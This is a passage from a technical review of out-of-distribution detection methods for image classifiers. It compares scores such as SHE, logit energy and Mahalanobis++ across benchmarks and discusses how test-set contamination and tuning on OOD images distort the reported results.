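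Moriai and colleagues found the opposite. SHE's average FPR95 was about half that of logit energy, both with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and with a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-100. Hofmann and colleagues' results lie in between, with an FPR95 of 31.2% for SHE on CIFAR-10. Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict.

OpenOOD's main results are AUROC values, whereas Moriai and colleagues mainly report FPR95. The two measures can rank detectors differently, as they do for KNN and energy on CIFAR-10. In Kim and Yoon's tests with CIFAR-100 images as the near-OOD data, the maximum logit had a worse AUROC than the softmax score (84.9% against 86.1%) but a better FPR95 (53.7% against 61.9%). SHE might look better in OpenOOD by FPR95, but a change of measure could hardly turn a deficit into a halving of the error rate.

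Moriai and colleagues' OOD sets include the resized LSUN images, which Zhang and colleagues exclude because visible artefacts make them too easy, and iSUN, which Hofmann and colleagues suspect has the same problem. SHE keeps its advantage over energy when these two sets are removed. The average FPR95 on the remaining seven is 7.7% for SHE and 16.6% for energy with CIFAR-10 as the known data, and 28.1% for SHE and 67.3% for energy with CIFAR-100. SHE also clearly beats energy on datasets that OpenOOD uses. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, for example, SHE accepted 16.2% of the house-number images and energy accepted 66.0%.

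*The preparation of the images.* Two datasets with the same name need not contain the same pixels. CIFAR networks take images of 32 by 32 pixels, so researchers must shrink or crop larger photographs. Moriai and colleagues and Hofmann and colleagues both tested SHE with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10:

| OOD data | SHE FPR95, Moriai and colleagues | SHE FPR95, Hofmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
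| SVHN | 17.5% | 35.1% |
| LSUN, cropped | 9.2% | 18.2% |
| Textures | 9.0% | 46.2% |
| Places365 | 0.3% | 42.6% |

The results differ by a factor of two on the first two sets and by a factor of more than a hundred on Places365. In the first study, SHE accepted none of the SUN scenes. Such low rates are surprising because some scene photographs show cars or animals, as CIFAR images do. They suggest that the prepared images differed from CIFAR in some obvious way. A better-trained network could also explain part of the gap, and neither study separates the two causes.

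Hofmann and colleagues suspected that the original SHE experiments used strong augmentation. Augmentation can matter for other scores. In OpenOOD, training with AugMix, which mixes several altered copies of each training image, raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K from 78.2% to 82.2%, but raised the softmax score's by only 1.5 points. The three ResNet-50s above show that training can change a ranking completely. The training recipe is therefore a plausible cause, but confirming it would require testing SHE on networks trained with different recipes.

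Tuning the score cannot explain much of the difference between SHE and energy, because SHE has no numerical setting to tune and energy normally runs at a temperature of 1. Researchers can still favour SHE through their choice of layer or network. Software differences, such as whether the code uses the predicted class or the best-matching one, could also change the results, but nobody has measured by how much on these benchmarks.

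SHE's performance on recent networks is still largely unknown. Neither Müller and Hein nor Kim and Yoon include it in their comparisons. *Hypercone Assisted Contour Generation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) includes it among twelve baselines and also tries SHE's stored patterns as centres for its own detector. The available evidence suggests that SHE takes little compute and sometimes beats the energy score, but not that it is generally better.

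### Which scores win at which distance

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier asked whether which family of detectors performs best depends on the network's features and on how unfamiliar the images are. They trained VGG-13, an older convolutional network, from scratch and fine-tuned a pretrained ViT. The known data were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and Tiny ImageNet. They used three training methods and five random seeds, and evaluated 22 scores, half based on the classifier's outputs and half on its features.

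The benchmark groups OOD datasets into near, mid and far by their distance from the known data. It converts every image to a vector with CLIP, computes four distance measures between each OOD dataset and the known data, and runs a clustering algorithm on the results. A dataset's group depends on the known classes. For example, images of house numbers are in the mid group for the CIFAR datasets and the far group for Tiny ImageNet.

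Their main measure, AUGRC, averages the risk of accepting a wrong prediction as the system accepts more inputs, so lower is better. For OOD detection, they compared OOD images only with correctly classified known images, so rejecting misclassified known images does not improve a detector's score.

The statistical comparison uses ranks, because the raw values differ greatly between datasets:

1. Rank the 22 scores within each combination of dataset, training method and measure.
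2. Use a Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would produce.
3. If they do, compare every pair of scores with Conover's test.
4. Find the groups in which no pair differs significantly, and keep those that contain the best-ranked score.

The result is a group of joint winners instead of a single winner. Being in the group means only that the data do not show a difference, so a small experiment can produce a large group.

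On VGG-13, logit energy and the maximum logit were the most frequent winners for near-OOD images. For the mid and far groups, three scores that use the feature geometry became more competitive:

- CTM is the cosine between an input's features and a typical feature vector of the class.
- fDBD measures the distance to the classifier's decision boundaries, relative to the distance from the global mean.
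- NNGuide multiplies logit energy by the input's similarity to its nearest training examples, weighted by their energy.

CTM is closely related to SHE, since dividing SHE's score by the lengths of its two vectors also gives a cosine. On these networks, the cosine version was the best single choice overall.

Results differed on the fine-tuned ViT, where no family of detectors dominated on near-OOD images. In the mid group, the best detector for three of the four known datasets was a reconstruction error, which measures how badly a nonlinear principal component model rebuilds the feature vector. In the far group, ViM and the length of the residual alone were among the best. On both networks, scores based on probabilities were best at detecting the classifier's mistakes on known images.

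Mahalanobis++ rarely reached the winning group in this small-image study, although it beat the plain Mahalanobis score in 93% of comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% on the ViT. But on ImageNet models it was the best score more often than any other, in 34% of cases compared with 6% for the plain version. These results are compatible because a ranking can transfer poorly between the two settings.

How the OOD images are grouped also affects the conclusions. With only near and far groups, eight scores tied for best for the ViT on far-OOD images with CIFAR-100 as the known data. Splitting off a mid group revealed a different winner at each distance. Switching from AUGRC to FPR95 mattered less, as the AUGRC winner stayed among the joint winners in 83% of the 48 cases. One weakness is that the OOD images include the resized LSUN set and iSUN.

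The same study tested cleaning the features before scoring them, by keeping only the directions in which the training features vary most. On the convolutional networks, this improved the plain Mahalanobis score in 50 of 64 comparisons, which fits the earlier finding that random variation in minor directions can hide the signal. The cleaned Mahalanobis score was still not among the best detectors.

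### Choosing a detector from neural collapse

If the best score depends on feature geometry, measuring that geometry might show which score to use. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier computed eight measures of neural collapse from the training data, such as how tightly classes cluster, how evenly their means are spaced, and how well the means align with the classifier's weights. The means were almost fully aligned with the weights in VGG-13 but far from aligned in the fine-tuned ViT. The detectors also tended to rank similarly on networks with similar measurements, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70 in the four training settings.

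For each score, they then trained a logistic regression to predict from the eight numbers whether the score would be among the winners. They fitted these models on VGG-13 networks and applied them to ResNet-18 networks. The method needs OOD results only for the networks used to fit the regressions. It produces a shortlist of about eight of the 22 scores for each new network.

The evaluation uses regret, the gap in AUGRC between the best score on the shortlist and the best of all 22. A regret of zero means that the shortlist contains the winner. The predicted shortlists cut regret by 55 to 80% compared with always using CTM, the strongest fixed choice:

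| OOD group | Always CTM | Random shortlist of the same size | Predicted shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 2.08 | 1.46 | 0.93 |
| Mid | 3.56 | 1.38 | 0.88 |
| Far | 2.57 | 1.43 | 0.50 |

The comparison with CTM overstates the method's advantage because it compares the best of about eight scores, picked with hindsight, with a single score. For this reason, even a random shortlist removes 30 to 61% of CTM's regret. Compared with random shortlists, the collapse measurements reduce regret by 36% in the near and mid groups and 65% in the far group. This is still a gain, but the user must then choose one of about eight scores without knowing which is best.

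The method's shortlists were about as good as random ones on 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned ViTs. The method also failed for far-OOD images on classifiers built on self-supervised features. The authors conclude that their measurements select detectors well only between closely related convolutional networks. There is better evidence for using a default such as Mahalanobis++ with the pretrained transformers that many people now use.

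### Medical and plant images

The ranking can change again on specialized images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier report that feature-based scores lead on the medical imaging benchmarks in *OpenMIBOOD* (2025). They also cite a study by Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger in which no score beat the largest softmax probability across all sources of failure in medical images. The two findings are compatible because the second study also counts a classifier's mistakes on familiar kinds of image, which softmax probabilities are good at detecting.

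Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, tested output-based scores on photographs of apple leaves. A ResNet-18 learned to distinguish healthy leaves from four diseases with a balanced accuracy of 93.4%, meaning that every class counts equally. It then received photographs of cars, textures and flowers:

| OOD data | Softmax AUROC | Energy AUROC | Softmax FPR95 | Energy FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
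| Cars | 48.2% | 51.6% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| Textures | 77.5% | 77.7% | 94.2% | 95.6% |
| Flowers | 41.5% | 40.4% | 100.0% | 99.6% |

At the usual threshold, both scores accepted almost every car as an apple leaf. Cars should be the easiest case, since they look nothing like the training images. The failure fits Yang and colleagues' argument that the logits of a classifier trained on one kind of image may not reflect the absence of the object, in this case a leaf.

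Replacing the softmax with five independent yes-or-no outputs raised AUROC to 75.1% on cars, 84.4% on textures and 79.4% on flowers, without training on any OOD images. With independent outputs, an input can receive a low probability for every class, which is impossible with a softmax because its probabilities must sum to 1. Fine-tuning with outlier images raised AUROC further, to at least 93.8% on all three sets. The study shows that the standard output scores can fail badly here, but not whether class representations would have succeeded, because Shah did not test a distance, Gaussian or Hopfield score.

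These benchmarks also don't include images that someone has deliberately altered to fool a detector, and none of the detectors guarantees protection against such inputs.

### Known classes among the test images

Errors in the test sets distort all these comparisons. Like Places365, many collections of "unfamiliar" images contain known classes, so the benchmark counts some correct acceptances as mistakes. If a share c of the OOD images really belongs to known classes, and the detector accepts these as readily as other known images, then

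measured FPR95 = (1 − c) × true FPR95 + c × 95%

At a contamination rate of c = 10%, a detector with a true FPR95 of 5% has a measured FPR95 of 14%, and one with a true FPR95 of 15% measures 23%. The first detector produces a third as many false positives, but its measured rate is only about 40% lower. Contamination therefore hides improvements most when detectors already have low error rates.

Results in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek et al., 2026) suggest how much known classes left in the test sets raise FPR95. The paper reports the best result from 21 detectors run on EVA02-L for each test set. On eleven popular sets in their original form, the best FPR95 ranged from 1.2% to 48.2%, averaging 22.6%. It was 12.2% on a pool of 2,715 images from the same sets, from which the NINCO team had removed known classes by hand. The pool weights the datasets differently, so the drop is not an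 exact measure of contamination. On NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, two other sets whose creators checked every image, the best FPR95 was 16.9% and 18.8%.

The reverse error also occurs in ImageNet's validation set, which supplies the familiar images in these benchmarks but contains pictures of things outside its 1,000 classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues started from 2,597 validation images that an earlier relabelling project had left without a class. Two annotators examined each image with the help of a model-written description, a reverse image search and examples of similar ImageNet classes, and a third joined them to settle disagreements. The annotators found that 962 images showed an ImageNet class and 655 clearly did not. They could not settle on a label for the remaining 980.

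The 655 images, about 1.3% of the validation set, became a new OOD benchmark. It is much harder than the others:

| Network | Best detector | Lowest FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Relative Mahalanobis++ | 80.2% |
| SwinV2-B | NAC | 73.3% |
| ViT-B | Mahalanobis++ | 69.0% |
| EVA02-L | Mahalanobis++ | 65.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | Relative Mahalanobis++ | 64.4% |

NAC scores an image by how often training images activate each neuron to a similar degree. Mahalanobis++ or its relative version was best on six of the eight classifiers in the study, but the leads are small. The lead over the runner-up was 2.1 points on the ResNet-50 and 2.8 on DINOv3-7B, while the standard error of an FPR95 measured on 655 images can be almost 2 points.

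These images are difficult partly because the people who collected ImageNet had already mistaken each one for a known class. For example, a freshwater fish was labelled "electric ray". More than half of the images show a close relative of the class on the original label. The benchmark is therefore a severe test of fine distinctions and does not estimate the error rate on everyday unfamiliar images.

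Text-based detectors can do better on this benchmark with the right negative labels. With labels from WordNet, eight image-text models averaged an FPR95 of 74.6%. Rozumnyi and colleagues then replaced these with the names of 20 close relatives of each ImageNet class, generated by a language model, which lowered the average to 58.6%. Using the true names of what the 655 images show lowered it to 13.8%. The image features therefore contain most of the information needed, and the difficulty is guessing beforehand which unfamiliar things will appear.

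Pretraining data, like the data used for outlier exposure, can include the classes that a benchmark treats as unfamiliar. Many of the 44 networks in Müller and Hein's comparison were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the source of SSB-hard. These classes are still OOD by the label definition, but the encoder may represent them better than truly new ones, so results on such sets can overstate how well a method detects new kinds of object.

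### Tuning on OOD images

Detectors with adjustable settings have an advantage when a benchmark supplies OOD images for tuning. OpenOOD v1.5 uses different classes for validation and testing, but sometimes takes both sets of images from the same source. For ImageNet, the 1,763 validation images come from OpenImage-O, and the rest of that collection is one of the far-OOD test sets. For CIFAR, the validation images come from Tiny ImageNet, which is also a near-OOD test set. Tuning can therefore favor settings that suit the style of images in these test sets.

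The chosen settings vary a lot between networks. In Kim and Yoon's experiments, the best exponent γ for GEN was 0.05 on the ResNet-50 and 0.5 on Swin-B. A user without OOD images would have to guess this value, so GEN's good averages partly reflect tuning. The largest softmax probability, logit energy at its usual temperature and Mahalanobis++ don't need this tuning.

A hyperparameter search can also put a detector at a disadvantage if it covers the wrong range. For ViM, Kim and Yoon tried principal subspaces of 64, 128 and 256 dimensions, and 256 worked best on every ImageNet network. ViM's designers had recommended 512 or 1,000, so a wider search might have improved its results.

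Picking the best detector after seeing the test results is a stronger form of tuning. When Rozumnyi and colleagues compared detectors on EVA02-L, ViM had the lowest FPR95 on plants, NNGuide on scenes, NECO on ImageNet-OOD and Mahalanobis++ on NINCO. In a deployed system, the detector has to be chosen in advance, and the error rate will be higher than these best results whenever another detector works better on the unfamiliar images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier avoided part of the problem by tuning every detector on known images alone, which is closer to what most users can do.
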